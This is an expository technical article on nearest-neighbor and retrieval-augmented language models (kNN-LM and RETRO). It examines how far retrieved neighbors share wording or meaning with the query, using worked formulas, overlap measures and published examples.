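# Shared wording and shared meaning in the text that nearest-neighbor language models retrieve

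## How language models predict from retrieved text

A retrieval-augmented language model searches a stored collection for passages that resemble the text so far and uses them to help predict the next word. Most language models have no such collection and store what they learned from their training text in numerical parameters, where it is hard to look up. People can read retrieved passages, so some researchers offer them as explanations of a prediction. How well the passages explain it depends partly on what they share with the text used to retrieve them, which may be a topic or a meaning, or only a name or a run of identical words.

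Most of the evidence comes from two designs that add a search to ordinary next-word prediction. Researchers at Stanford University and Facebook AI Research introduced kNN-LM, the k-nearest-neighbor language model, in 2019, and DeepMind introduced RETRO, the Retrieval-Enhanced Transformer, in 2021.

### Next-token prediction and perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), "blue" or "clear" is likely to follow "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", and "refrigerator" is not. Counting which words have followed the same opening before rarely gives usable estimates for long openings, because most long word sequences have never occurred, even on the whole web. Neural language models instead turn the preceding text into a vector, a list of numbers, and compute the probabilities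 from that. They predict tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words.

To score a model, researchers run it over a test text and note the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of that probability. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over all N tokens of the test text:

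$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

A model that always spread its probability evenly over 20 candidates, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 20. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity is an old measure that is still in use. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a common standard for comparing different developers' models.

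Two perplexities are comparable only if they are computed on the same test text and in the same units, since a model that predicts word pieces makes more and easier predictions than one that predicts whole words. The test text must also be absent from the training text, or the probabilities will be too high. Retrieval makes this condition harder to meet, because an ordinary model trained on a test passage may retain little of it, whereas a retrieval model can look the passage up during the test.

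### Building a kNN-LM

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, observed that a language model represents the preceding text as a vector and then predicts the next word from that vector. They suspected that models are better at the first step than the second. Even English speakers who cannot name a Dickens novel know that "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote" can be continued in the same way. If a model represents those two phrases with similar vectors, a stored text that continues one can help it continue the other.

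Construction begins with a language model that has finished its training. The researchers run it once over a corpus. At each position i the model computes a vector f(cᵢ) for the context cᵢ, meaning everything up to that point, and the corpus itself supplies the token wᵢ that came next. They save the two as a pair:

$$(k_i, v_i) = (f(c_i),\, w_i)$$

The vector is the key and the token is the value, and the full set of pairs is the datastore. A corpus of 103 million tokens yields about 103 million pairs. The model's parameters do not change, but the datastore needs a lot of storage. *MLP Memory* (2025) puts a datastore of that size at nearly 500 gigabytes, even for the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

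The calculation does not use the words of the stored context again. To read a neighbor, a person has to go back to the place in the corpus where the pair came from.

At prediction time, the model processes the query context x and produces its own distribution over next tokens, p_LM, along with the query vector f(x). A search program then fetches the k keys nearest to the query vector. Khandelwal and colleagues used 1,024 neighbors and measured nearness by squared Euclidean distance, here written dᵢ. Comparing the query with all 103 million keys would be slow, so the program sorts the keys into 4,096 clusters beforehand and searches only the 32 closest clusters. It can therefore miss some of the nearest keys.

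Each neighbor receives a weight, a softmax of its negative distance, so that near neighbors count for more and all the weights add up to 1:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(-d_i)}{\sum_{j}\exp(-d_j)}$$

The neighbors' vote for a token y is the total weight of those neighbors whose value is y:

$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) = \sum_{i:\,v_i = y} w_i$$

The final prediction mixes this vote with the model's own distribution:

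$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)$$

The mixing weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Khandelwal and colleagues tried different values on validation text, separate from the test text, and settled on 0.25 for Wikipedia articles.

### A worked example

Suppose the query context ends with "in Bizet's", the next word is "Carmen", and the search returns only three neighbors.

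| Value of the neighbor | Squared distance | exp(−distance) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmen | 1 | 0.368 | 0.705 |
| opera | 2 | 0.135 | 0.259 |
| Carmen | 4 | 0.018 | 0.035 |

The vote for "Carmen" is 0.705 + 0.035, or 0.74. If the model by itself gives "Carmen" a probability of 0.167, the mixture is 0.25 × 0.74 + 0.75 × 0.167, about 0.31. The loss on this token falls from 1.79 to 1.17.

The mixture improves on the model whenever the neighbors give the correct token a higher probability than the model does. If no neighbor holds the correct token, the final probability is three quarters of the model's own, which adds 0.29 to the loss whatever probability the model gave. The possible reduction in loss is much larger. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one in a thousand and every neighbor holds that token, the final probability is about one in four, and the loss drops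 from 6.9 to 1.4. A kNN-LM can therefore retrieve useless neighbors for many tokens and still have a lower average loss than the model alone.

The exponential makes a neighbor's weight fall quickly with distance. The neighbor at distance 1 has about twenty times the weight of the one at distance 4, though both hold the same word. Some later versions reduce this difference by dividing every distance by a constant, the temperature, before taking the exponential. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026) does this with kNN-LMs built on two GPT-2 models. A temperature of 10 would bring the three weights in the example to about 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28, and the vote for "Carmen" down to 0.66. *Memory Decoder* (2025) reports that, in practice, the neighbors typically give probability to only two or three tokens out of a vocabulary of 50,257. With GPT-2 Large, the most probable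 token receives 93% on average.

### RETRO reads its neighbors

A datastore with one vector for every token takes up a lot of storage. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, calculated that a kNN-LM would need 15 terabytes to cover the four billion tokens of Wikipedia. Their model, RETRO, stores passages instead and needs 215 gigabytes for the same text.

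RETRO stores text in chunks of 64 tokens. BERT, an earlier Google language model whose parameters stay frozen, turns each chunk into a series of vectors, and the average of these is the chunk's key. The value is the chunk together with the 64 tokens that followed it in the original document. RETRO also divides its input into 64-token chunks. After each one, it finds the stored chunks whose keys are closest to that chunk's average BERT vector and uses their values, which are 128 tokens each, to help predict the next chunk. It predicts the first chunk of a text without any retrieved text.

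RETRO uses retrieved passages through cross-attention. A small network, the encoder, converts every retrieved token into a vector. At each position in the chunk being predicted, RETRO computes a weight for each vector and adds the weighted combination to its internal state. It does this at several layers, and training sets the parameters that determine the weights. RETRO can therefore learn what to extract from a passage, whereas a kNN-LM applies a fixed formula.

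In a kNN-LM, each neighbor's effect on the prediction is easy to calculate. Neighbor i adds exactly λwᵢ to the probability of the token stored as its value and nothing to the probability of any other token. In the worked example, the nearest neighbor contributes 0.176 of the final probability of 0.31. RETRO instead takes retrieved passages as input, so its output can't be divided into a contribution from each passage. A passage can raise the probability of a word that doesn't appear in it, or have no effect.

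The audit is limited, though, because a kNN-LM never processes its neighbors' text while predicting. If two stored contexts are the same distance from the query and both are followed by "Carmen", they count equally, even if one describes the performance under discussion and the other only shares a turn of phrase. A difference in meaning between stored contexts affects the prediction only if it changes their distances from the query.

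### The test collections and the first results

Two collections of English text recur in this research. *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) introduced WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles that the site's editors had rated "Good" or "Featured". Its training portion has 28,475 articles and 103 million tokens, with a vocabulary of 267,735 words, and its test portion has another 60 articles. *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (Rae, Potapenko and colleagues, 2019) introduced PG-19, a set of 28,752 books published before 1919 that contains about two billion words. The books come from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright works. They average 69,000 words each, compared with 3,600 for a WikiText-103 article. Books also repeat one another less than encyclopedia articles do, so a search finds fewer near-copies.

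In the main kNN-LM experiment, on WikiText-103, Khandelwal and colleagues started with a model that had 247 million parameters and a test perplexity of 18.65. Adding the datastore lowered the perplexity to 16.12, then the best published result on that test. This cut the loss by about 0.15 per token, which is equivalent to raising the typical probability of the correct token by about 16%.

The datastore for that experiment held only the model's training text, so retrieval improved prediction without supplying new information. Khandelwal and colleagues tested whether memorizing the training text would help as much. They trained a copy of the model without dropout, the usual safeguard against memorizing, until it predicted every token of the training set perfectly. Mixing that copy's predictions with the original model's lowered validation perplexity by 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the datastore.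 The researchers conjecture that a model that memorizes its training text in its parameters ends up with vectors that generalize poorly, and that a datastore avoids this trade-off.

Searching more text improves predictions further. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia improved from 19.59 to 13.73 on a separate Wikipedia test when it could search a datastore of three billion tokens. The same kind of model trained on all three billion scored 15.17, so in this experiment searching the larger text worked better than training on it.

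In *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a model of the same design on 2,000 books from PG-19, about 150 million tokens, and used those books as the datastore. Retrieval lowered test perplexity from 50.95 to 43.93. The starting perplexity is far higher than on WikiText-103, partly because the text and vocabulary differ, but the reduction is about 14% in both cases.

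Borgeaud and colleagues later rebuilt kNN-LM on their own model and had it search four billion tokens of Wikipedia. This lowered perplexity on the WikiText-103 test set from 22.96 to 19.54. RETRO reached 18.97 searching the same text, so voting and reading performed similarly when given equal material. Their comparison lists the original kNN-LM score of 16.12 as a result with three billion tokens of Wikipedia, but the search in the original paper covered the 103-million-token training set.

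These figures don't show what text the search retrieved. The worked example above simplifies a case that Khandelwal and colleagues print in full. The query context describes a singer named Gauthier, who made her operatic debut at Pavia in 1909 as Micaela, and ends with "in Bizet's". The model gave the next word, "Carmen", a probability of 0.167, and the neighbors gave it 0.624. The heaviest neighbor they show, with a weight of 0.356, is a sentence about new operas that Mahler brought to a theatre. The second is a passage on piano music that borrows Bizet's themes, where the next word is "opera", and the third is about a London theatre that hosted premieres. All three contexts concern music or the stage and end with "Bizet's", but none mentions Gauthier, Pavia or Micaela.

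A reader could take the Mahler sentence as the basis for the model's prediction of "Carmen", and researchers have begun to build on this kind of reading. *TokenShapley* (2025), for example, uses a kNN-LM datastore to trace a model's output back to particular tokens in its context. But the search compared vectors, and the three passages would look much the same whether the shared subject or the shared word had brought them close to the query. This raises the questions of what neighbors and queries generally have in common, and whether it matters to someone who reads the neighbors as an explanation.

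## Ways to measure what a query and its neighbor share

Some measures count the words that a query and its neighbor have in common, and others compute a distance between learned vectors. Two pairs of contexts show how much word counts can differ from similarity in meaning. The first, from Khandelwal and colleagues, has "Dickens is the author of" as the query context and "Dickens wrote" as the stored context. Suppose both continue with "Bleak House". The second pair is invented. Its query context is "Anna owes Ben money, so the bill goes to", with the target token "Anna", and its stored context is "Ben owes Anna money, so the bill goes to", followed by "Ben".

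The Dickens contexts share one word and mean nearly the same thing. The debt contexts contain the same nine words but swap debtor and creditor. In the calculations below, each word is one token and punctuation doesn't count.

### Shared runs of words

Borgeaud and colleagues wanted to know how much of RETRO's test text also occurred in its training data. They split the test text into chunks of up to 64 tokens and fetched the ten closest training passages for each one. They then found s, the longest run of tokens that the chunk shares with those passages, and divided it by the chunk's length m:

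$$r(C) = \frac{s}{m}$$

The result, r, is 0 if no token matches and 1 if the whole chunk occurs in one of the passages. In a full chunk of 64 tokens, a run of eight gives 0.125. If each query context above is treated as a chunk, the longest shared run in the Dickens pair is "Dickens", and r is 1/5, or 0.2. In the debt pair it is "money so the bill goes to", and r is 6/9, or 0.67.

Because r depends only on the longest shared run, a chunk with one shared run of eight tokens gets the same r as a chunk with five such runs. The measure also assigns a single number to as many as 64 predictions, so if retrieval lowers the average loss in a chunk, we can't tell from r whether predictions improved on the copied tokens or on the others.

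Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, therefore measured each token separately. Their leftward overlap is the length of the longest run that ends at the target token and also occurs in a neighbor:

$$n(x_i) = \max\{\, j : x_{i-j+1},\dots,x_i \text{ occurs in a neighbor} \,\}$$

A token that appears in no neighbor has an overlap of 0, and so does every token in the first chunk of a text, because RETRO retrieves nothing for that chunk. An overlap of 1 means that the token appears in a neighbor, but never after the token that precedes it in the test text. Borgeaud and colleagues took gains on chunks with at most eight consecutive shared tokens as a sign that RETRO generalizes. Norlund and colleagues object that even such short runs can account for large drops in loss.

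Both example pairs have a leftward overlap of 1, for different reasons. "Bleak" occurs in the stored Dickens text as the next word, though after "wrote" instead of "of". "Anna" occurs in the stored debt text as the person who is owed money. If a kNN-LM retrieved these neighbors, the first would add probability to the right word and the second to the wrong word. Short overlaps can also arise by chance. A 128-token passage is very likely to contain "the", so an overlap of 1 on that word indicates almost nothing.

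### Counts of shared words

Unigram overlap counts shared single tokens in any order. Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023), in *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, applied it to RETRO. Zouak, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *What the Query Remembers*, a study of searching Classical Arabic poetry, express it as the fraction of the query's tokens that also occur in the document:

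$$C(Q,D) = \frac{|\text{tok}(Q) \cap \text{tok}(D)|}{|\text{tok}(Q)|}$$

This gives 0.2 for the Dickens pair and 1 for the debt pair. Word order doesn't affect the score, so swapping debtor and creditor doesn't change it. A shared "is" also counts as much as a shared "Dickens".

TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. If a collection has N passages and a word t occurs in df(t) of them, its weight in a passage D is the number of times it occurs there, tf(t, D), multiplied by a measure of its rarity:

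$$w(t,D) = \text{tf}(t,D)\,\ln\frac{N}{\text{df}(t)}$$

The weights of all the words in a text form a vector. To compare two texts, one can scale their vectors to length 1 and measure the distance between them or the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the weights have the same proportions and 0 when the texts share no weighted words. Drozdov and colleagues used the last 32 tokens of each context.

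Suppose a collection has 1,000 passages. "Dickens" occurs in one of them, "author" in 20 and "wrote" in 50, while "is", "the" and "of" occur in all of them, so their weight is 0. The cosine for the Dickens pair is 0.80, four times the unigram overlap, because the one word they share is the rarest. The score doesn't depend on the similar meanings of "wrote" and "is the author of". If "disliked" were as common as "wrote", replacing "wrote" with "disliked" would leave the score at 0.80.

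BM25, a ranking formula from the 1990s, adds two corrections to the same idea. In a common form, with idf(t) for a word's rarity, |D| for the passage's length and L for the average length, it is

$$\text{BM25}(Q,D) = \sum_{t \in Q} \text{idf}(t)\,\frac{\text{tf}(t,D)\,(k_1+1)}{\text{tf}(t,D) + k_1\left(1-b+b\,|D|/L\right)}$$

The constant k₁ limits the effect of repeating a word, and b sets how strongly the formula penalizes long passages. Doostmohammadi and colleagues used 0.9 and 0.4. With those values, in a passage of average length, the first occurrence of a word contributes its idf, a second brings the total to 1.31 times the idf, and further repetitions can never bring it above 1.9 times the idf. In the debt pair, the stored context gets exactly the same score as a copy of the query would.

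A simpler measure counts the named entities (people, places, organizations and works) that both texts mention. The share of the query's names that also appear in the neighbor is 1 for both pairs. The count depends on spelling unless a program first matches variants like "US" and "United States", and it doesn't measure what the texts say about those entities.

| Measure | Dickens pair | Debt pair |
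|---|---|---|
| Longest shared run, r | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Leftward overlap, ending at the last context word | 0 | 6 |
| Leftward overlap, ending at the target token | 1 | 1 |
| Unigram overlap | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| TF-IDF cosine | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Share of the query's names | 1.00 | 1.00 |

None of these measures ranks the Dickens pair, whose meanings agree, above the debt pair.

### Whether the target token counts

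In the debt pair, leftward overlap is 6 if the run ends at the last word of the query context and 1 if it ends at the target token. The first number describes only text that the search can use, while the second depends on the target token, which is unknown during the search.

Most of the measures used on RETRO include the text being predicted. Leftward overlap ends at the target token by definition, and Doostmohammadi and colleagues computed unigram overlap between the retrieved passages and the chunk being predicted. For r(C), Borgeaud and colleagues also used the chunk being scored to search for the passages, whereas RETRO reads passages found with the chunk before it. So r(C) measures how much of the test text appears in nearby passages in the collection, but the model may never have received those passages. The TF-IDF comparison by Drozdov and colleagues covers only the contexts and leaves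 out the target token.

If a measure of overlap includes the target token, its correlation with the gain from retrieval is partly automatic. In a kNN-LM, a neighbor helps only if its stored token is the correct next one. RETRO can use a retrieved passage in other ways, but it can still copy the next word if the passage contains it.

Finding the target token in a neighbor also does not show that the search matched on wording. A passage about Dickens's novels probably contains "Bleak House" because of its subject, and a search that worked purely by meaning would retrieve many passages that contain the target token. Words that the neighbor shares with the query context are better evidence of why the search placed the two close together.

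### Sorting predictions and changing the text

Researchers can sort predictions by how much the query and its neighbor overlap and compare the gains from retrieval, or they can change the overlap and measure the gain again. Drozdov and colleagues did both. They sorted queries into 20 equal groups by closeness to their top neighbor, once using hidden-state distance and once using TF-IDF distance. Later they rebuilt the datastore without the sequences of eight or more tokens that it shared with the test text.

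Sorting examples into groups and comparing them shows only a correlation. The neighbors of a formulaic encyclopedia article may repeat its phrases, discuss the same subject and use the same common words, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Changing the text gives better evidence of cause, provided that little else changes. When Drozdov and colleagues deleted a shared sequence, they also dropped the tokens in a 200-token window around it, so that its context wouldn't leak into the datastore. This probably removed text on the same subject too, so the missing sequence wouldn't fully explain any drop in the gain from retrieval.

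Zouak and colleagues used both methods on the same queries, in a search task where no language model made predictions. Each query describes a poem as a person who half remembers it might, and 80 of the 244 queries repeat at least three consecutive words from the poem. The researchers compared BM25 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that turns each text into a vector. BM25 put the right poem in its top five results for all 80 queries that repeat the poem's wording and for 62% of the other 164. The embedding model did so for 86% of the 80 and 65% of the 164.

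The queries that quote might also have been more specific, or about poems that are easier to find. To test this, one of the researchers rewrote the quoted words in 79 of the queries but kept the names and the request the same. BM25's success rate fell from 100% to 65%, and the embedding model's fell from 86% to 67%. Adding half a verse from the poem to the 164 other queries raised BM25's success rate by 38 percentage points and the embedding model's by 13 to 23, depending on which part of the poem the words came from. The rewriting is the better test of wording, because an added half-verse also adds information about what the poem says. It also shows that embedding search can depend on exact words, though less than BM25 does.

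### Distances between learned vectors

RETRO measures the distance between a chunk C and a stored chunk N by comparing their average BERT vectors:

$$d(C,N) = \lVert \text{BERT}(C) - \text{BERT}(N) \rVert_2^2$$

A sentence-embedding distance is the distance between two vectors, each representing a whole sentence or passage. BERT wasn't trained to compare passages, so Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues replaced it with Sentence-BERT, which was. Many studies report the cosine between the two vectors instead. If u and v have length 1, their squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos(u, v), so both measures rank neighbors in the same order.

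Hidden-state distance, the one a kNN-LM uses, has the same form:

$$d(x,c_i) = \lVert f(x) - f(c_i) \rVert_2^2$$

Here f comes from the language model itself. Both distances depend on a trained network, so they cannot be computed by hand for the example pairs.

An embedding can be computed from little more than word counts. *Luxical* (2025) describes a model that produces its embedding by passing TF-IDF weights for short word sequences through a small network. Most embedding models process the whole text, but the distance between two vectors may still not reflect differences in meaning that the vectors contain. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, computed sentence embeddings in three ways and found that the similarity between two versions didn't predict how they compared on linguistic tasks. They conclude that linguistic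 information lies in weighted combinations of a vector's dimensions. Cosine similarity, which weights every dimension equally, reflects only shallow similarities.

### Lexical bias in sentence embeddings

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 change the wording and the meaning of texts separately and measure how their embeddings change. A measure of meaning should change little when only the wording changes. Frank and Afli (2025), in *PTEB*, tested this on collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The score is the correlation between the embedding model's ranking of the pairs and the human ranking, multiplied by 100. After a language model paraphrased the texts, the scores of five embedding models fell by 3.9 points on average, and by 10.5 points on the worst collection. Part of the drop may come from imperfect paraphrases, which scored 4.26 out of 5 for similarity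 to the originals in another round of automatic rating.

Names have an especially strong effect. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested dense retrievers, which search by comparing learned vectors, on 250 questions, changing how each document spelled the name in the question. For example, one question asks when "Seyhun" was born, and the document uses either "Seyhun" or "Houshang Seyhoun". Both versions contain the answer. When the question used the short form, two retrievers, Contriever and Dragon+, scored the document with the same form higher by 14 and 17 times the standard error, where 2 would already be significant. When the question used the long form, documents with the long form scored higher, so the effect isn't simply a preference for short names.

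In a harsher test, Fayyaz and colleagues paired a document that repeated the name but lacked the answer with one that gave the answer among unrelated sentences. Eight retrievers preferred the document with the answer in 0.4% to 8% of cases. The test does not separate the effect of the repeated name from the effects of position and length, because the answer also came later and in a longer document.

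Embeddings can reflect shared names more than shared meaning. *What is in a name?* (2025) reports that most of the embedding models tested placed a story closer to one with the same names and the opposite meaning than to the same story with different names.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of three sentences. One group starts with "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes". Its paraphrase begins "Individuals are positioned close to a table", and its distractor keeps the original wording except that the boxes are closed. A model passes if the sentence and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Two embedding models were nearly perfect when the distractor named a different person or place. They did much worse when it changed an attribute, such as whether the boxes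 are open, or a relation, such as whether a motorcycle is parked inside or outside a building. The debt pair keeps both names and reverses their relation, which is the kind of change such models handle poorly.

Negation produces similar errors. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have similar embeddings. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences that differ only in "may" versus "may very well". Their cosine similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

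Embeddings can also reflect a prediction of the answer, which makes the query context harder to separate from the target token. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, gave eight retrievers questions about known facts and pairs of passages that were identical except for the answer. They also measured how strongly each retriever's underlying network predicted the usual answer over the alternative when given no passage. The stronger this prediction, the more the retriever favored the passage with the usual answer, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.52 across the retrievers. Correlations of 0.13 to 0.30 remained when the passage with the usual answer was about a different relation from the one in the question. A passage can therefore lie close to a query partly because it contains a predicted answer that isn't in the query.

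### Hidden states and the next word

The language model behind a kNN-LM is trained only to predict the next word, so this link is even more direct in its hidden states. Training should push the vectors of the two Dickens contexts closer together, because they have the same likely continuations, and those of the two debt contexts further apart, because their likely continuations differ. But other contexts share a next word and little meaning. "The opposite of hot is" and "He sneezed all week because he had a" can both continue with "cold", and a model can predict it in both without representing them as similar in subject.

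Drozdov and colleagues call hidden-state distance "semantic similarity", which assumes that closer hidden states share more meaning. If retrieval helps more as that distance falls, the reason could be shared meaning, shared wording or similar expected continuations.

Tests inside language models also show strong effects of wording. Rizwan and colleagues applied their three-sentence test to each layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models. Distractors with shared words caused errors in every layer, though fewer in the later ones. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how similar neuron activity was for the same word in two senses, such as a financial bank and a river bank, and for two different words with the same meaning. The same word in different senses produced more similar activity in all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In the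 largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for the different words.

In GPT-2, the advantage of the word form shrank toward the later layers, from 74% to 29% of the range between the most and least similar kinds of pair. Ait Hou and Hwa measured neurons at the ambiguous word itself, while a kNN-LM key comes from the model's final layer and represents a whole context. Their result makes it plausible that wording affects the keys, but they did not measure that effect.

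Sentence-embedding distance isn't an independent check either. In the RETRO experiments by Doostmohammadi and colleagues, passages that were closer by this distance also tended to share more words with the text being predicted (rank correlation 0.46), so sorting predictions by embedding distance partly sorts them by word overlap.

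## What a search through a model's hidden states retrieves

Training shapes hidden states to predict the next token, so two contexts may have nearby hidden states if they share a name, phrase, grammatical pattern or subject that leads to similar continuations. The published examples include all of these, often several at once.

### Why contexts land close together

To predict the next token, a language model multiplies its final vector for the context, h(x), by a vector u for each word in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the results into probabilities:

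$$p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(u_y \cdot h(x))}{\sum_{z}\exp(u_z \cdot h(x))}$$

The context affects the prediction only through the vector h(x), so contexts with different continuations need different vectors. Contexts with the same continuations can share a vector, no matter how much they differ in other ways.

In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens to the hidden-state vectors when a large enough model trains for long enough. Suppose that "She opened the" and "He painted the" both occur many times in the training text, and that "door" and "window" both follow each phrase but no other word does. The vectors for the two phrases end up pointing in the same direction, even if "door" is the usual word after one and "window" after the other. This happens because the part of each vector that encodes which words ever follow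 the phrase becomes much larger than the part that encodes how often each word does.

Zhao and colleagues checked this on a four-layer model with a vocabulary of 104 words and a 12-layer model trained on 100 short stories. Ordinary models stop training well before this limit, which is probably fortunate, because a long context usually occurs only once in a corpus, with a single next word. In the limit, every context followed by "Carmen" would therefore get a vector pointing in the same direction, regardless of its subject. The model that Khandelwal and colleagues trained to predict every training token perfectly may have had such vectors, which would help explain why it generalized poorly.

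In an ordinary language model, the similarity between hidden states increasingly reflects the next word from layer to layer. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, collected 1,000 occurrences of each of 100 words and checked what each occurrence had in common with its nearest neighbors. In six-layer language models, neighbors in the higher layers were less likely to share the preceding word and more likely to share the following one. The hidden states also first gained information about the grammatical structure of the sentence so far, then lost it as information about the rest of the sentence built up.

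A text's nearest neighbors can change completely between layers. In one example from *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025), the ten nearest neighbors of a text at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B include none of the ten nearest at layer 30. Six of the layer-30 neighbors are also among the ten nearest at layer 40 of Gemma-2-9B, a model from a different company, so the late-layer neighbors aren't arbitrary. The researchers found no superficial feature that links them and don't claim to know why they are neighbors.

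### Which vector to use as the key

The final vector h(x) is not the best key for a datastore. Each layer of a transformer, the type of network used here, has two parts. Self-attention combines information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes the vector at each position separately. Khandelwal and colleagues built datastores from vectors taken at several points in the last layer, with and without layer normalization, which rescales a vector's entries to a standard range. With no datastore, validation perplexity was 17.96.

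| Source of the key in the last layer | Perplexity without normalization | Perplexity with normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Input to self-attention | 17.14 | 16.76 |
| Input to the feed-forward network | 17.06 | 16.06 |
| Output of the model | 17.07 | 17.01 |

All six keys lowered perplexity. The normalized input to the feed-forward network lowered it most, by 1.90, twice as much as the normalized output. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that self-attention may contribute more to representing the input and the feed-forward network more to predicting the next word. If they are right, the best key keeps information about the context that the output has lost, and its neighbors should resemble the query more in wording or subject. The layer-by-layer results of Voita and colleagues fit this reading, but Khandelwal and colleagues compared only the keys' perplexities, not the neighbors they retrieved.

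Without normalization, the feed-forward input was no better than the model's output. The length of the vectors affects the vote, because doubling it multiplies all the squared distances by four and concentrates the weight on far fewer neighbors. The researchers tuned the mixing weight for each key but used no temperature, so some keys may have done badly because of their scale.

Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, found the same ordering with a 268-million-parameter model that had a perplexity of 21.75 on WikiText-103. Keys from just before the feed-forward network lowered the perplexity to 19.17, and keys from just after the network lowered it to 20.73. As another explanation, they propose that the model's own prediction already uses the later vector, so searching with it adds little, whereas the earlier vector provides a second view of the context.

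To test this, they discarded the datastore and trained a second output layer on the earlier vector. This layer had one vector for each word in the vocabulary. Mixing its predictions with the model's own lowered perplexity to 20.35, which achieved a little over half of the gain from retrieval without retrieving any neighbors. Giving each word up to nine vectors did no better. The individual stored contexts therefore seem to contribute something that a trained output layer doesn't.

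### Five published examples

Khandelwal and colleagues looked through cases in which the neighbors' vote was much better than the model's own prediction, and printed some of the neighbors for five of these cases.

In the clearest match, the stored context is nearly a copy of the query context. The query describes the importance of the Gallipoli campaign to Australians and New Zealanders and ends with people gathering on Anzac Day "in both nations, as well as Turkey, to". The next word is "honour", which the model gave a probability of 0.025. The stored context received a weight of 0.995 and has almost the same two sentences, with one run of 37 identical words and another of 21. It ends with "and indeed in Turkey, to", so counting matching words leftward from "honour" stops after two and misses most of the copying.

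The second query is about the Natives, a New Zealand rugby team that the player Joseph Warbrick organized. It ends with "Having made a significant impact on the", and the next word in the text is "development". The model gave this word a probability of 0.124, and the neighbors gave it 0.998.

| Subject of the stored context | Ending shared with the query | Next word | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warbrick and the Natives | impact on the | development | 0.998 |
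| A sports club | impact on the | district | 0.00012 |
| Another sportsman | impact on the | game | 0.000034 |
| A series of games with manga adaptations | a significant impact on the | development | 0.00000092 |

All four retrieved passages share the trigram "impact on the" with the test passage. The last one shares the longest ending and has the right next word, but it has the smallest weight. The four weights fall as the subjects get further from Warbrick's team.

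The weights also show how far apart the distances are. In the ratio of two softmax weights, the denominators cancel:

$$\frac{w_1}{w_2} = \frac{\exp(-d_1)}{\exp(-d_2)} = \exp(d_2 - d_1)$$

For the first two neighbors, the gap is

$$d_2 - d_1 = \ln\frac{0.998}{0.00012} \approx 9.0$$

The gap between the first and the last is about 13.9. We can recover only the differences, so the first two squared distances could be 1 and 10 or 101 and 110. A weight of 0.998 means that a neighbor is much closer than the other neighbors, but it may still be far away. The result also depends on the scale of the vectors. With a temperature of 10, the first neighbor would have only about 2.5 times the weight of the second.

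The third query, about the rock band U2, ends with "For the PopMart Tour of 1997—", and the next word is "1998". The neighbor with the most weight mentions the same tour and years. The others, about a rugby league club, a delayed construction project and the television series *The X-Files*, share only the beginning of a date range with the query.

The fourth example is the "Carmen" prediction. Its second-heaviest neighbor contains "Carmen" in the title of a piano piece, but the neighbor's value is "opera", so it adds nothing to the vote for "Carmen".

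The last query compares *Mycena maculata*, a mushroom, with a similar species. It ends with "In age, it", and the next word is "develops". All four printed neighbors describe fungi and end with "it". The neighbor with the highest weight ends with "At maturity, it", which means nearly the same as the query's ending, and its next word is also "develops". But its weight is only 0.031, compared with 0.029, 0.028 and 0.018 for the others, which continue with "generally", "has" and "can". Those three describe species of *Mycena*, while the one with the highest weight is about a different genus.

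| Next word | What the heaviest neighbor shares with the query | Weight | Squared-distance gap to the second neighbor printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| honour | Nearly the whole passage | 0.995 | About 5 |
| development | Names, subject and a three-word phrase | 0.998 | 9.0 |
| 1998 | Name of the tour and the start of a date range | 0.936 | 4.9 |
| Carmen | Composer's name and a general subject | 0.356 | 1.3 |
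| develops | Type of description and a paraphrased phrase | 0.031 | 0.07 |

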